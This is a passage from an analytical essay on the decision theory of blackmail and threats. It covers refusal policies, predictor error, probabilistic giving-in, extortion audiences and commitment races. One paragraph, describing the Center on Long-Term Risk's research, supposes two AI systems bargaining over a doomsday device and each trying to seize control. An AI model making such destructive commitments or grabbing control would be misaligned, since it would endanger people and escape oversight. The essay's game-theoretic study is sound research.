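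Now suppose Alice can spend $7,000 to simulate Bobble. In one equilibrium, Bobble cheats 7% of the time, while Alice simulates it with probability 5/6 and otherwise trusts it blindly. Alice expects to gain $16,250 and Bobble $25,000, so in this equilibrium Bobble is better off because Alice can model it. The old outcome, in which Alice walks away, is still an equilibrium. Kovařík and colleagues prove that when a lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation, cheap enough simulation always allows an equilibrium that is better for both players.

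In other games, being modeled only hurts the player who is modeled. Suppose each player picks a whole number from 1 to 10. The simulated player pays $1 if the numbers match and receives $1 if they don't. Without simulation, he expects 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $1 = $0.80. If simulation is free, the other player always matches his number and he loses $1. None of his policies meets the guarantee, and the refusal test doesn't apply because the other player makes no demand.

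Prediction can also hurt both players. In another example, one player proposes a joint business that would be worth 100 to each. If the second player accepts, she protects her share with a four-letter password. If the first player guesses it, he ends up with 200 and she gets −10, but if he guesses wrong, he goes to prison and loses 999. There are 456,976 possible passwords, so without simulation he doesn't guess, and they go into business. If he could easily simulate her, he would predict her password and steal the money. She foresees this and declines, so both miss out on the 100.

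Threats can have the reverse effect. Kovařík and colleagues discuss games with one equilibrium that favours the simulator, another that favours the simulated player, and a third that both like less. If someone pays the simulator to simulate, so that it always does, only the first remains. A refuser whom a blackmailer has studied is in the simulated player's position, and without the prediction she might have threatened him.

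These results assume that the simulator always chooses its best response to what it learns and that its simulations are perfectly reliable. These assumptions fit the mechanical blackmailer, who starts her program only when doing so benefits her, but exclude a threatener who predicts refusal and does the harm anyway, to its own detriment. Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption about best responses limits how widely their results apply.

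### When parties misstate the baseline

Even with an agreed definition, the target would often have to rely on the other party's account of what that party would otherwise have done. People face the same problem in moral trade, where parties with different values agree to support something that each thinks worthwhile. Suppose a fund for animal welfare and a fund for global health agree to share the cost of persuading a company to raise slower-growing chickens. The chickens would suffer less, and farmers would use fewer antibiotics, which would slow the spread of resistant bacteria. Each fund has to trust what the other says it would have done with its money without the deal.

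Each fund also has a reason to understate how much it likes the joint campaign. If the animal fund says the campaign is only slightly worse than its favourite project, the health fund may suspect that it would have paid for the campaign anyway. If it says the campaign is much worse, it can ask the health fund to pay a larger share. The lie may not be worthwhile, though, since a convincing false record could require years of giving to causes the fund thinks are worse.

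Funds can make their claims easier to believe by publishing how they choose projects and following the same method for years. An outside evaluator can also estimate the counterfactual. In California's carbon market, evaluators project what emissions would have been without an offset project, measure the actual emissions, and treat the difference as the project's effect.

Negotiators who make threats misstate baselines too. Armstrong's examples include one who says he has no quarrel with you but isn't sure he can control his army, and another who says his president is crazy and needs some concession. Each presents the harm as something that will happen unless you help him prevent it. The firm by the river could do the same by claiming that dumping saves it $500 when dumping would cost it money. If the target believes the claim, it pays $800 to stop something the firm would never have done.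 The target might be able to check the claim against the firm's disposal costs, but it has no such records to check for a distant predictor that it knows only through its own model.

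## When predictions are sometimes wrong

If a blackmailer sometimes writes to refusers by mistake, whether refusing is still the better policy depends on how often she does so. A target often can't check how accurate a predictor is.

### The test with probabilities

Let qP be the probability that the blackmailer threatens a target whose policy is to pay, and qR the probability that she threatens one whose policy is to refuse. The demand costs the target D and the harm costs it H. On average, a payer loses qP × D and a refuser loses qR × H, so refusing is the better policy only if

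qR × H < qP × D.

In the repaired test, L(refuse) becomes qR × H and m becomes qP × D, both of which include the cases where she forecasts wrongly. Suppose the mechanical blackmailer is right 99% of the time about payers and refusers alike. It then threatens 99% of payers (qP = 0.99) and 1% of refusers (qR = 0.01). Paying costs 0.99 × $1,000 = $990 on average, and refusing costs 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000, so the target should pay. Under the original refusal test, the target should refuse, because a forecast of refusal would still have prevented the threat. The original test doesn't account for how often refusers are wrongly forecast to pay.

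If she makes both kinds of mistake at the same rate, refusing is better only when that rate is below D/(D + H), which is just under 0.1% here. At 0.09%, refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs about $999. At 0.11%, refusing costs $1,100 and paying still costs about $999.

The size of the harm therefore matters, though it didn't when the predictor was perfect. If someone demands $1 and threatens a loss of $1 billion, refusing is better only if their predictions are wrong less than about once in a billion letters. Schwarz's blackmailer also wants only $1, and he probably isn't accurate enough for refusing to be better. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, the victim should pay unless the blackmailer is wrong less than once in a million letters.

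Prediction errors matter much less in the cases where the target should pay. The hitchhiker should pay if the driver reads people correctly more than about 50.03% of the time, and the target should pay Omega if Omega's forecasts are right more than 50.5% of the time. In both cases a correct forecast of refusal costs the target the large sum, so even a slightly informative predictor makes paying worthwhile. In blackmail, the refuser loses the large sum only when the predictor errs, but a few such errors outweigh the small payments saved by refusing.

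### Paying almost every time

These figures treat qP and qR as fixed. Both are fixed at 1 for the dentist whose colleagues pay for their own reasons. But a blackmailer who studies her target decides whether to threaten it based on whether she expects to profit. The target can influence that decision without always paying or always refusing. It can pay with some probability p, for example by rolling dice when a letter arrives.

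Let g be what she gains from a payment and c what she loses by carrying out the harm. Her average profit from a threat is

p × g − (1 − p) × c,

which is positive only if p is greater than c/(c + g). This is how the dentists' blackmailer arrived at five in six, since $5,000/($5,000 + $1,000) = 5/6. In mechanical blackmail, c is $1,000,000 and g is $1,000, so the threshold is about 0.999. A target that pays 998 times in 1,000 already makes threats a bad investment.

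The table compares several values of p. It assumes that the blackmailer has a 99% chance of threatening a target that always pays, and a 1% chance of mistakenly threatening each of the others, which are unprofitable to threaten.

| Probability of paying | Blackmailer's average result per threat | Target's average loss per threat | Target's average loss overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $10,000 |
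| 0.99 | −$9,010 | $10,990 | $110 |
| 0.998 | −$1,002 | $2,998 | $30 |
| 0.999 | −$1 | $1,999 | $20 |
| 1 | +$1,000 | $1,000 | $990 |

Paying with probability 0.998 costs the target about $30, against $990 for always paying and $10,000 for always refusing. It removes the blackmailer's incentive almost as well as refusal does, and on the rare occasions when she makes the threat anyway, the target nearly always escapes the harm.

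The 1% error rate is least plausible near the threshold. A blackmailer who mistakes a target that pays with probability 0.998 for one that pays with probability 0.9995 will expect a profit of about $500 and send a threat. Blackmailers are unlikely to mistake a firm refuser for such a reliable payer. If the 0.998 target received a threat every time, it would lose $2,998 on average, which is worse than always paying but much better than refusing at a 1% error rate. It does better than a target that always pays as long as it receives threats less than about a third of the time.

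The policy also needs dice that the blackmailer can't predict. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss this problem in a version of an old story about a man who tries to flee from Death. Death uses perfect predictions to list where each person will be tomorrow. Choosing a city with a pseudorandom generator doesn't help the man, because Death can predict its output, but a truly random coin would give him a 50% chance of surviving. Likewise, a blackmailer who could predict the target's dice would write only when they were going to come up "pay". She would collect $1,000 in 99.8% of cases and never publish anything, and the target would do better to refuse outright.

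Suppose the target has received a real letter and the dice come up "refuse". Paying would still save it $999,000, so Schwarz's objection applies in full, even though the target does what he recommends in the other 998 cases out of 1,000. If the target would pay anyway, its real probability of paying is 1, and a blackmailer who understands this will threaten it.

### Unfair offers

Mikhail Samin's 2024 post *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, also available as a paper, extends this idea from blackmail to bargaining. He took the extension from a serial novel by Yudkowsky in which children learn to play the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing.

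Suppose the sum is $10 and the responder considers $5 each fair. She could reject anything less, which would give proposers a reason to offer $5, but she would get nothing from those who offered $4. Samin recommends accepting $4 with a probability just under 5/6. The proposer, who keeps $6 if she accepts, then averages slightly less than the $5 he would get from an even split. By the same rule, she accepts $1 with a probability just under 5/9. A reader suggested accepting with a probability equal to the share offered, which would be 40% for a $4 offer. Proposers would still do best by offering $5, but she would reject half of those fair offers. Samin's version accepts as often as possible without making unfair offers more profitable than fair ones.

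In the novel, the children learn that a rejection is not a punishment. *Probabilistic Negotiation* includes the passage with the sums changed to $10. One reason the passage gives for leaving the proposer some expected gain is that a bad offer "could be an honest mistake". In a later game, two children solve a puzzle together before one of them divides the prize. Sometimes one has had to work much harder than the other, so they can honestly disagree about what is fair.

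Yudkowsky gave an earlier version in *Ultimatum Game*, a wiki article last updated in 2016. He suggested accepting an offer of q dollars out of $10, when q is less than 5, with probability (5/(10 − q))^1.01. The exponent makes the proposer's average gain fall slightly as the offer gets worse. He rejected the policy of turning down every offer below one's idea of fair, because two people who put the fair share at $5 and $4.99 could end up with nothing. He also rejected accepting every offer, because a proposer who predicted this would offer very little. He presented his solution as an informal suggestion and acknowledged that nobody had derived a formal one from first principles.

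People in experiments respond similarly but more harshly. The table compares acceptance rates from one paper that Yudkowsky cites with the rates his formula gives.

| Offer | People accept | Proposer's average gain | Formula accepts | Proposer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 96% | $4.80 | 100% | $5.00 |
| $4 | 79% | $4.74 | 83% | $4.99 |
| $3 | 45% | $3.15 | 71% | $4.98 |
| $2 | 27% | $2.16 | 62% | $4.98 |
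| $1 | 20% | $1.80 | 55% | $4.97 |

With these responders, an even split is the proposer's best offer by a small margin. But among participants who scored high on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures whether people check an intuitive answer before giving it, 92% accepted $4. A proposer who knew this would offer them $4 and expect to keep $5.52 on average, compared with $4.95 for an even split.

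Responders also accept $2 much more often when they know the experimenter did not allow the proposer to offer more. That proposer would have offered $2 to a refuser too, so rejecting it deters nothing. Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that people behave as if others were reasoning about their policy. Responders might instead be forgiving a proposer who had no choice.

The harshness may serve to make up for other people's leniency. Suppose you accept $3 offers 70% of the time, which gives the proposer $4.90 on average, while more lenient people accept them 90% of the time, which gives him $6.30. If he can't tell you apart and more than one person in 14 is lenient, he earns more on average by offering everyone $3 than by offering $5. To make the $3 offer unprofitable, you would have to reject it more often. A blackmailer who can't tell her targets apart poses the same problem. If just over half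 of them always pay and the rest pay with probability 0.998, threatening all of them becomes profitable.

### Chicken and a general threshold

Samin's other example is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If neither swerves, each loses 100. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 5. If both swerve, each gets 0. He considers it fair to toss a coin to decide who swerves, which is worth (5 − 1)/2 = 2 to each driver on average.

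If the other driver commits to going straight, Samin swerves with probability 97%. The other driver then expects 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, less than the 2 he would expect from the coin toss. Samin expects to lose 3.97. Always swerving would lose her only 1, but it would reward the commitment. Never swerving would lose her 100 each time.

One formula covers all these cases. Let f be what the other party would get if it made no demand. The target should keep its probability of giving in below

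(c + f)/(c + g).

In mechanical blackmail, f is zero and the threshold is c/(c + g), as before. In the ultimatum game, a rejected proposer loses nothing he already had, so c is zero. With f at $5 and g at $6, the threshold is 5/6. In Chicken, it is (100 + 2)/(100 + 5), or about 97.1%. For the blackmailer, f is what she would get by leaving the target alone, but in bargaining it depends on what the target considers fair.

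Under Samin's proposal, the target accepts a demand with the same probability however it came about. If a proposer has bound himself to offer $4 whatever happens, the responder still accepts slightly less than 5/6 of the time, because accepting more often would reward people for binding themselves.

### Publishing the odds

These policies deter only if the other party knows about them. *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes its writer's attempt to use one at work, where he ran a risk analytics team at a financial technology company. Before his annual review, he gave his boss the probabilities that he would stay: 100% if he got the highest rating, 90% after an average rating, 70% after a below-average one, and 50% if the company put him on a performance improvement plan. He got an average rating, rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die, and stayed.

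He didn't show his boss the roll, because he did not want to give more notice than necessary if he lost. He had offered to commit in advance to a random seed that could be checked later, but his boss thought this unnecessary. The story shows that someone can carry out the procedure, but not that it changed the rating, which might have been average anyway.

Commenters thought that in many workplaces the employee would lose his colleagues' trust because of it. One also argued that published odds can't get a rational opponent to offer more than a firm minimum would, and may encourage an over-optimistic one to make a low offer and hope for a lucky roll. That is true of the offer itself, but the odds help once a low offer arrives, because the responder still has a good chance of a deal.

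### Not knowing what the other party stands to lose

To choose p, the target has to estimate c, g and sometimes f. Samin advises it not to give in at all if it knows nothing about the other party's payoffs. If it has some information, it should give in with a probability low enough that the threat is certain not to be worthwhile.

Even partial ignorance of c, the blackmailer's cost of publishing, is expensive. Suppose the target knows only that c is between $10,000 and $1,000,000. To be safe, it must use the lower figure, which gives a threshold of $10,000/$11,000, or about 0.91. If it pays with probability 0.9, each threat costs it 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,900 on average. With a 1% chance of a mistaken threat, its expected loss is $1,009, slightly more than the $990 it would lose by always paying. Knowing c exactly would have reduced the loss to about $20 or $30.

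A target that knows nothing about the other party's payoffs refuses outright, which costs $10,000 at the same error rate. Samin answers that agents who decide this way will rarely receive threats. For these sums, that helps only if "rarely" means less than about one time in a thousand, and such a target is unlikely to know how often the other party makes mistakes. One reader also objected that, taken literally, the advice means a driver shouldn't swerve for a rolling boulder.

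### A second offer after the first refusal

Another commenter asked what happens if the proposer can try again. With 12 chips to divide, he could first offer 1 and keep 11, which the responder accepts with probability slightly less than 6/11. If she rejects, he offers 2, then 3, and so on until she accepts. She never gets more than her fair share this way and may get much less.

She could decide to reject every later offer that is worse than fair, but Samin points out that this can be exploited too. With $10 to divide, the proposer offers $1, which she accepts about half the time, and then offers an even split if she rejects it. He expects (9 + 5)/2 = $7 and she expects $3. Samin suggests that she reject the opening offers of anyone who bargains this way and make counteroffers until the other party will go no further, randomising only on the final offer.

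The commenter was not convinced, because people sometimes have good reasons to come back with a better offer. Their alternative may have turned out worse than they expected, or they may have learned something about what the goods are worth. Refusing to reopen talks would prevent deals that benefit both sides, and the responder often can't tell whether a new offer reflects new information or is a tactic. Samin did not give a rule for telling them apart.

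Repetition undermines the response to blackmail in the same way. Suppose the blackmailer can send a second letter before she has to publish, and the target randomizes again. The chance that it refuses both times is 0.002 × 0.002 = 0.000004, so it ends up paying with probability 0.999996. That is above the threshold, so a threat now earns her $996 on average. To prevent this, the target has to randomize once for the whole threat and stick to the result, however many letters follow.

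### Disagreeing about what is fair

Under this procedure, two parties with different ideas of a fair share lose part of what they could have divided. If each thinks they deserve $6 out of $10, the proposer offers $4, and the responder accepts slightly less than two times in three because she thinks he should keep only $4. If each thinks they deserve $8, he offers $2 and she accepts slightly less than one time in four.

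One reader of Samin's post thought that in real negotiations, where there are many more things to disagree about, the losses could be nearly as bad as those from never giving in. The children in the novel avoid these losses by gradually converging on a shared idea of fairness. But the same reader noted that a person who revises her idea of fairness whenever others reject it can be pushed into accepting less. Samin replied that an adult bargaining with aliens probably shouldn't revise it, and certainly not towards an unequal split. Refusing to revise it protects her from exploitation but doesn't reduce the losses.

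Parties who agree on a principle can still disagree about the facts. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a used car is worth $5,000 to the only seller in town and $8,000 to the only buyer, so an equal split of the $3,000 gain sets the price at $6,500. If the buyer convinces the seller that the car is worth only $7,000 to him, the equal split appears to be $6,000. She accepts that price with certainty, and the lie saves him $500. Yudkowsky devised his proposal after Armstrong proved that no bargaining method can both use up all the available gains and leave nobody with a reason to lie about what he wants. The proposal's occasional rejections give up some of those gains in return for better incentives. They discourage a buyer from openly demanding more than his share, but they don't deter a lie about the car's value that the seller believes.

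*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, proposes a bargaining method that doesn't require a shared idea of fairness. The group works to prevent catastrophic conflicts between powerful AI systems, and argues that even advanced ones might not agree on a fair division. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how parties bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. The parties make the same demands as before but agree to make failure less destructive. In one example, two AIs demand 50% and 80% of what they are negotiating over, and the clash would lead one of them to set off a doomsday device. If both have agreed in advance to a less destructive fallback, each tries to seize control without the device.

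For threats, the agenda suggests a surrogate goal, something the target starts to treat as valuable so that others will threaten it instead of what the target originally cared about. If the mechanical blackmailer threatened a surrogate, the target would lose nothing it had originally cared about in the two cases out of 1,000 where the dice say "refuse".

However, the target can't keep paying with the same probability when the threat is against the surrogate. If harming the surrogate costs the blackmailer only $10,000 and the target still pays with probability 0.998, a threat earns her about $978. The agenda's condition is that the target should give in to a surrogate threat exactly as often as it would to an original threat that cost the threatener the same to carry out, which here means less than 91% of the time. The Center on Long-Term Risk also expects parties to refuse such arrangements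 if making failed bargaining less harmful would encourage the other side to demand more, and it lists the precise statement of that requirement as an open problem.

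## Threats made in spite of a forecast of refusal

Under the refusal test, the target complies with a threatener who would harm even someone they knew would refuse, provided that complying would prevent the harm. This gives every threatener a reason to become someone who punishes refusers, or to appear to be one.

### Punishing one target to frighten the rest

Punishing a refuser can be worthwhile if other people are watching. Suppose a racketeer demands $1,000 from each of the twenty shop owners on a street. Burning down a shop costs her $5,000 in trouble and risk, and costs its owner $50,000. If the street had only one shop, she would gain nothing by burning it, so she would leave a known refuser alone. With twenty shops, one fire may keep the other nineteen owners paying, so she spends $5,000 to secure $19,000. Burning the first shop is then worthwhile even if she knew from the start that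 its owner would never give in. The fire is therefore in B(refuse), and under the refusal test the owner should pay.

Armstrong made this argument, without the sums, in a 2020 LessWrong post, *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*. He thought the extorter might hope that one target resists, because punishing him would make the other nineteen pay in full, while without an example she might get twenty grudging, partial payments. A target who has proved that he never gives in is no safer for it, because the extorter harms him to make the others pay.

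Armstrong contrasted extorters with negotiators who threaten to blow up a deal. A negotiator who does this once to get better terms elsewhere scares off his other partners, who can deal with someone else. A shopkeeper can't avoid a racketeer in the same way. When readers asked for a sharper distinction, the proposed test was whether the extorter would gain by threatening someone she knew could not be extorted and then carrying out the threat at a loss to herself.

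The example in that exchange was a retailer as large as Walmart, which pays $1 to investigate a supplier. No supplier will go below $10. One that the retailer has already investigated makes a final offer of $10.50. The retailer turns it down and publicises the refusal, although a replacement will cost at least $11, including the investigation. If the replacement costs $11, the retailer has spent 50 cents on its reputation, and it recovers that money as soon as one other supplier drops its price from $10.50 to $10.

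By this definition, extortion is a demand backed by a harm in B(refuse), so under the refusal test the target should give in to extortion. In 2011, LessWrong commenters had used "extortion" for demands that a target does better to refuse. Armstrong acknowledged that his terms don't fully match ordinary usage.

He also asked how the number of people on each side changes the incentives.

| Threateners | Targets | Armstrong's example | Effect on threats |
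|---|---|---|---|
| One | One | The United States and the Soviet Union in the Cold War | Neither side has an audience, and the result depends on individuals |
| One | Many | A protection racket | The threatener gains by punishing refusers |
| Many | One | A government that won't negotiate with terrorists | The target gains by refusing, even at great cost |
| Many | Many | None | Both sides want a reputation, and several outcomes can be stable |

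The third row may explain why refusing terrorists has served some governments well, though a reader pointed out that France pays ransoms while Israel sends commandos. The first row also has an exception, because the target can be the audience for the punishment. Another reader noted that a blackmailer with several compromising photographs can publish one to make the same person pay for the rest.

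The racketeer's fire works only on owners in the street who respond to it. If she has to burn out every refuser to keep the rest in line, three refusers leave her spending $15,000 to collect $17,000. With four, she spends $20,000 to collect $16,000, so she would not start if she foresaw four refusers. Like the dentists' blackmailer, she needs five in six to pay. But if one of the four pays after all, the racket is profitable again and the other three lose their shops. And if a single fire is enough to frighten everyone who can be frightened, fifteen owners would have to refuse before the fire stopped being profitable.

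### Binding oneself in advance

A threatener without an audience can instead commit to the harm before considering what the target would do. Armstrong described this route in *The Blackmail Equation* (2010), his account of a model that Yudkowsky had presented at a workshop. In the model, the Baron and the Countess would each lose 100 units of utility if their affair came out. She can pay him 10 units or nothing. He chooses a tactic that fixes what he will do in either case.

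| Baron's tactic | If she pays | If she doesn't | Her best reply | Result for Baron | Result for Countess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not-a-word | Silent | Silent | Don't pay | 0 | 0 |
| Blabbermouth | Reveals | Reveals | Don't pay | −100 | −100 |
| Anti-blackmail | Reveals | Silent | Don't pay | 0 | 0 |
| Blackmail | Silent | Reveals | Pay | 10 | −10 |

The Countess in this model takes the Baron's tactic as fixed and gives the best reply to it. He knows this, so he chooses blackmail. Since she always pays, he never has to reveal anything, and it doesn't matter how much the revelation would hurt him. Armstrong remarks that the Baron could add a promise to sell his own children into slavery and burn his own palace. The Baron can work out how she would respond to each of his tactics, while she treats the one he chose as beyond her influence. Yudkowsky called this advantage a superior epistemic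 vantage.

A reply under the post objected that the workshop had reached a narrower conclusion. The Baron can blackmail a Countess who is built to take his tactic as fixed, but she might instead be built to refuse whatever he does. Blackmail would then bring him −100 and silence 0, so a Baron who knew this would keep quiet.

A Countess who follows the refusal test refuses a Baron who adjusts to forecasts and pays one who doesn't. Suppose the Baron can choose whether to adjust. If he does, he predicts that she will refuse and gets nothing. If he first commits to blackmail regardless of his forecast, he gets 10. He therefore commits, and she loses 10, the same amount she would have lost by paying every blackmailer.

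A threatener can get the same result by sending someone else. A commenter under Samin's post on threats suggested that an agent might present its terms through a subordinate with no authority to change them, much as companies have customer service staff turn people away. The subordinate would carry out the harm whatever he forecast, so if we treat him as the predictor, the harm is in B(refuse). Another commenter answered that the relevant agent is whoever sent him. The sender is the better choice of predictor, because his forecast determined whether a subordinate was sent at all.

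### Bandits who might attack anyway

Some threateners don't need an audience or a commitment, because they would gain from carrying out the harm itself. In a discussion of Yudkowsky's fiction, LessWrong users considered bandits who tell farmers to hand over half their wheat or die. One participant read Yudkowsky as saying that if the bandits could get what they want by killing the farmers, this isn't a threat in the technical sense, and the farmers should give in. Another replied that bandits should then always act as though they were willing to kill, even when they are bluffing.

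Suppose the wheat is worth $10,000 and the bandits demand $5,000 of it. A strong band would lose $7,000 in a fight, so attacking a village that refused would still leave it $3,000 ahead. A weak band would lose $12,000 and end up $2,000 behind. Both bands make the same threat, but only the strong one would carry it out. An attack would cost the farmers the equivalent of $100,000.

If the farmers could tell the bands apart, they would pay the strong ones and refuse the weak ones. If they can't, they have to treat both alike. A village that refuses everyone loses $100,000 each time a strong band comes. A village that pays everyone loses $5,000 to each strong band and to each weak band that its payments attract. Refusing is better only if paying attracts more than nineteen weak bands for every strong one. A few strong bands can therefore lead the farmers to pay many imitators. The participant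 who raised the problem concluded that this policy is much more complicated than never giving in to threats, since the farmers have to estimate who is bluffing.

A threatener who simply enjoys doing harm is easier to deal with. If she would harm even a target she knew would refuse, but would rather have $1,000 than the pleasure, the target should pay her when the harm would be worse for it than losing $1,000. If she would take the money and do the harm anyway, the target should refuse, because paying would prevent nothing.

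### Applying the test one step earlier

The first comment under *The Blackmail Equation* contained a repair. Its writer suggested that the Countess commit to being open to blackmail only from agents who would try it even if she were certain to refuse. She would leave out any agent who had made himself that way to take advantage of this exception. MBlume's answer about the man who taught himself to enjoy cruelty had the same form. As a rule for the target, it reads:

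*Before paying a threatener who would harm a known refuser, ask whether it would have become such a threatener had it forecast that the target would refuse even then. If not, refuse.*

The words "even then" matter because a Baron deciding whether to bind himself needs to know how the Countess responds to bound blackmailers, not ordinary ones. If she would refuse bound ones too, he would lose 100 by binding himself, so he doesn't. The table gives the Countess's result under four policies, both against a Baron who forecasts her correctly and can choose whether to bind himself, and against one who was always going to carry out the threat.

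| Countess's policy | Baron who can choose | Baron who was always like this |
|---|---|---|
| Pay every blackmailer | −10 | −10 |
| Refusal test | −10 | −10 |
| Refusal test applied one step earlier | 0 | −10 |
| Refuse every blackmailer | 0 | −100 |

The third policy does at least as well as the others in both columns, but to follow it, she has to know which Baron she is facing.

Samin drew the same distinction when he answered the reader who had asked about the rolling boulder. He said you should swerve if giving way has no effect on how many boulders come, and hold your course to the extent that giving way brings more of them. He later added that you should also stand firm against someone who turned himself into a boulder because he expected some possible agents to swerve, whether or not he tried to predict you in particular.

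Those two answers can conflict. Suppose a man who has never thought about you rolls boulders down a mountain road because nine drivers in ten swerve into a lane where he collects a toll. Samin's addition implies that you should hold your course, because the man acted on an expectation about drivers. Samin's first answer implies that you should swerve, since holding your course won't reduce the number of boulders unless many other drivers are deciding as you do. You are in the same position as the dentist, and if nobody shares your reasoning, you will survive only by following the first answer.

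### How far back to go

Examining only the Baron's own decision to threaten may not be enough. A Baron who expects the Countess to do this could have someone else make the decision, or his father could have brought him up to carry out every threat because the family lives on blackmail. The first commenter closed this loophole by excluding agents whom anyone had deliberately modified, but that wording excludes too much. An electricity company may deliberately program its billing system to cut off everyone who doesn't pay, with no discretion for the staff. If it would have done so even had it forecast that a particular customer would refuse, she should pay her bill.

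The wording also does not cover causes that nobody intended. Suppose the Baron has a violent temper, which is common in his family because his ancestors' victims usually paid. Nobody chose the temper, but it would be rarer if those victims had refused. Unless the victims reasoned as the Countess does, her refusal would not have affected his ancestors, so she should pay him.

The search can therefore stop at the last step that would have gone differently if this target's policy had been different. Earlier steps don't matter, even if they happened largely because other people paid. To find that last step, we have to decide what else would have been different if the target had been a refuser, and decision theorists disagree about this even in the simple case of the dentist.

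As with the firm that cancelled its safe disposal, the target also has to know how the threatener came to be that way, and an accurate model of the threatener might not reveal this. Two Barons might have identical minds today, although one was born with his and the other was deliberately given his. Even a complete copy of the Baron's source code might not show why someone wrote it, and a Baron who bound himself has an incentive to destroy the evidence.

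If the Countess can't tell which kind of Baron she faces, she is in the farmers' position. With a demand of 10 and a harm of 100, refusing every bound Baron is better only if paying would create more than nine of them for each one who would have been bound anyway. A commenter on Samin's post argued that such uncertainty is just part of the game, and that possible deception by a cleverer party isn't a problem for decision theory in particular. That is a fair defence of the general theory, which can weigh these chances like any others. But the rule itself is of little use here, because a target who doesn't know the threatener's history has to compare the average results of its policies instead.

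Some agents would ignore the history even if they knew it. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) calls an agent "consequentialist" if it chooses only by expected consequences, regardless of whether someone's earlier malice produced its present options. Facing a bound Baron, such an agent compares losing 10 with losing 100 and pays. Kokotajlo argues that these agents can get caught in commitment races, where each wants to bind itself as soon as possible.

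### Two parties who ignore each other

The repair works if the threatener looks at the target's policy before binding itself, but it might decide not to look. A comment from the Center on Long-Term Risk under Samin's post made this the main objection to his optimism about threats. Both sides have to choose whether their conduct will depend on the other's strategy, and each benefits from ignoring the other's strategy if the other then adapts. The threatener may leave alone a target that refuses whatever the threatener has done, and the target may give in to a threatener that threatens whatever the target's policy is.

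Under the comment's classification, the refusal test is a strategy that depends on the threatener, and the Baron exploits that dependence by binding himself. We can set out the choice as a game using his and the Countess's payoffs.

| | Baron adjusts to his forecast | Baron threatens whatever he forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| **Countess follows the refusal test** | Both get 0 | Countess −10, Baron 10 |
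| **Countess refuses in every case** | Both get 0 | Both get −100 |

If the Baron's choice were already fixed, the Countess would never lose by following the test, so refusing in every case helps her only if it changes what he chooses. If he would certainly threaten a Countess who followed the test, refusing in every case is better for her only if it has more than a 90% chance of keeping him from threatening. Similarly, threatening in every case is better for the Baron only if there is more than a 91% chance that she gives way. If each is 95% sure that the other will adapt, both commit and both lose 100.

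In the comments on *The Blackmail Equation*, one reader thought that whoever commits first wins, so a Countess who publicly swore off paying before the Baron made his threat would be safe. Others replied that an agent can simply act as though it had already committed. Committing first would then give no advantage, but a Baron can also act as though he had committed long ago. Another reader pointed out that the payoffs in the story allow the Countess to blackmail the Baron in turn and get her money back, since the scandal would hurt him as much as her. In a more general discussion, a commenter argued that any abstract proof that agents can protect themselves from blackmail by commitment would also prove the opposite if the roles were exchanged.

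Updateless decision theory does not by itself determine which side adapts to the other. A later LessWrong post imagines an updateless agent that has only a vague idea of its opponent. The agent worries that if it thinks further, it will work out what the opponent will do and then have to adjust. So it commits to being aggressive at once, expecting the opponent to notice and back down. An opponent who reasons the same way also commits to aggression, and they end up in the conflict both wanted to avoid.

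Yudkowsky replied there that a rational agent should never need to avoid information, because it can respond to whatever it learns as its earlier self would have wished. The post's writer agreed, but said the earlier self still has to decide which information should affect its conduct. If the Countess decides in advance to adapt to bound Barons, they will exploit her, and if she decides not to, she will sometimes lose 100. Her best choice depends on her beliefs about Barons at the time, the Baron's depends on his beliefs about Countesses, and the two sets of beliefs may not fit together.

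DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), makes a similar case against a common bargaining proposal, to commit to a fair demand and reject others in proportion to their unfairness. He thinks this solves the whole problem only under one of two assumptions. The first is that practically all capable agents reason so much alike that one agent's choice of the fair policy settles the others' choices. He doubts this because agents that share a decision theory can still differ in how they model a problem and in what evidence they notice. The second is that the other side chooses its policy as the best reply to yours. He asks why you should be confident of that when you have just refused to choose your own policy as a reply to theirs.

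Samin's rule of sometimes giving in reduces the damage. Against a bound Baron, the Countess would pay with a probability just below 10/11. On average, each threat would then cost her about 18, instead of the 100 she loses by always refusing, and the Baron would lose slightly. A Baron who compares his options in advance has no reason to threaten her. But one who bound himself wrongly believing that she would always pay loses almost nothing on average, so the rule gives him little reason to be careful.

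Yudkowsky has argued that commitment races happen only between agents who behave foolishly towards anyone who seems committed, because committing early gains nothing against a responder who randomises. But when others said they had worked on the general problem for years and got stuck, he agreed that there was a basic structural issue he didn't know how to resolve. He said he had been describing properties that a solution would need.

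### What might favour refusers

The objection shows that the two sides have the same kind of reason to ignore each other, but their reasons may still differ in strength. The Center on Long-Term Risk allowed for this in its comment but warned that some differences might favour the threatener.

The most obvious difference is what the threatener loses by carrying out the threat. A threatener who loses c by doing the harm and gains g from a payment should ignore forecasts only if the chance that the target pays is above c/(c + g). A target who loses D by paying and H from the harm should always refuse only if the chance that this prevents the threat is above 1 − D/H. As before, this assumes that the threatener would otherwise be sure to threaten.

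| Case | Threatener must be this sure the target gives way | Target must be this sure refusing prevents the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical blackmail: demand $1,000, harm costs each side $1,000,000 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Alice's button: demand $1,000, harm costs Bob $10,000 and Alice $500 | 33% | 90% |
| Demand $1,000, harm costs the target $2,000 and the threatener $100,000 | 99% | 50% |

When carrying out the threat would hurt the threatener far more than the target, as in the last row, refusing is much the safer commitment. But pressing the button does Alice little harm and is ruinous for Bob, so she can come out ahead even if she is wrong two times in three, while he can do so only if he is wrong no more than one time in ten. The harm that threateners suffer by carrying out their threats therefore doesn't favour targets in general, and threateners will tend to look for cases like Alice's.

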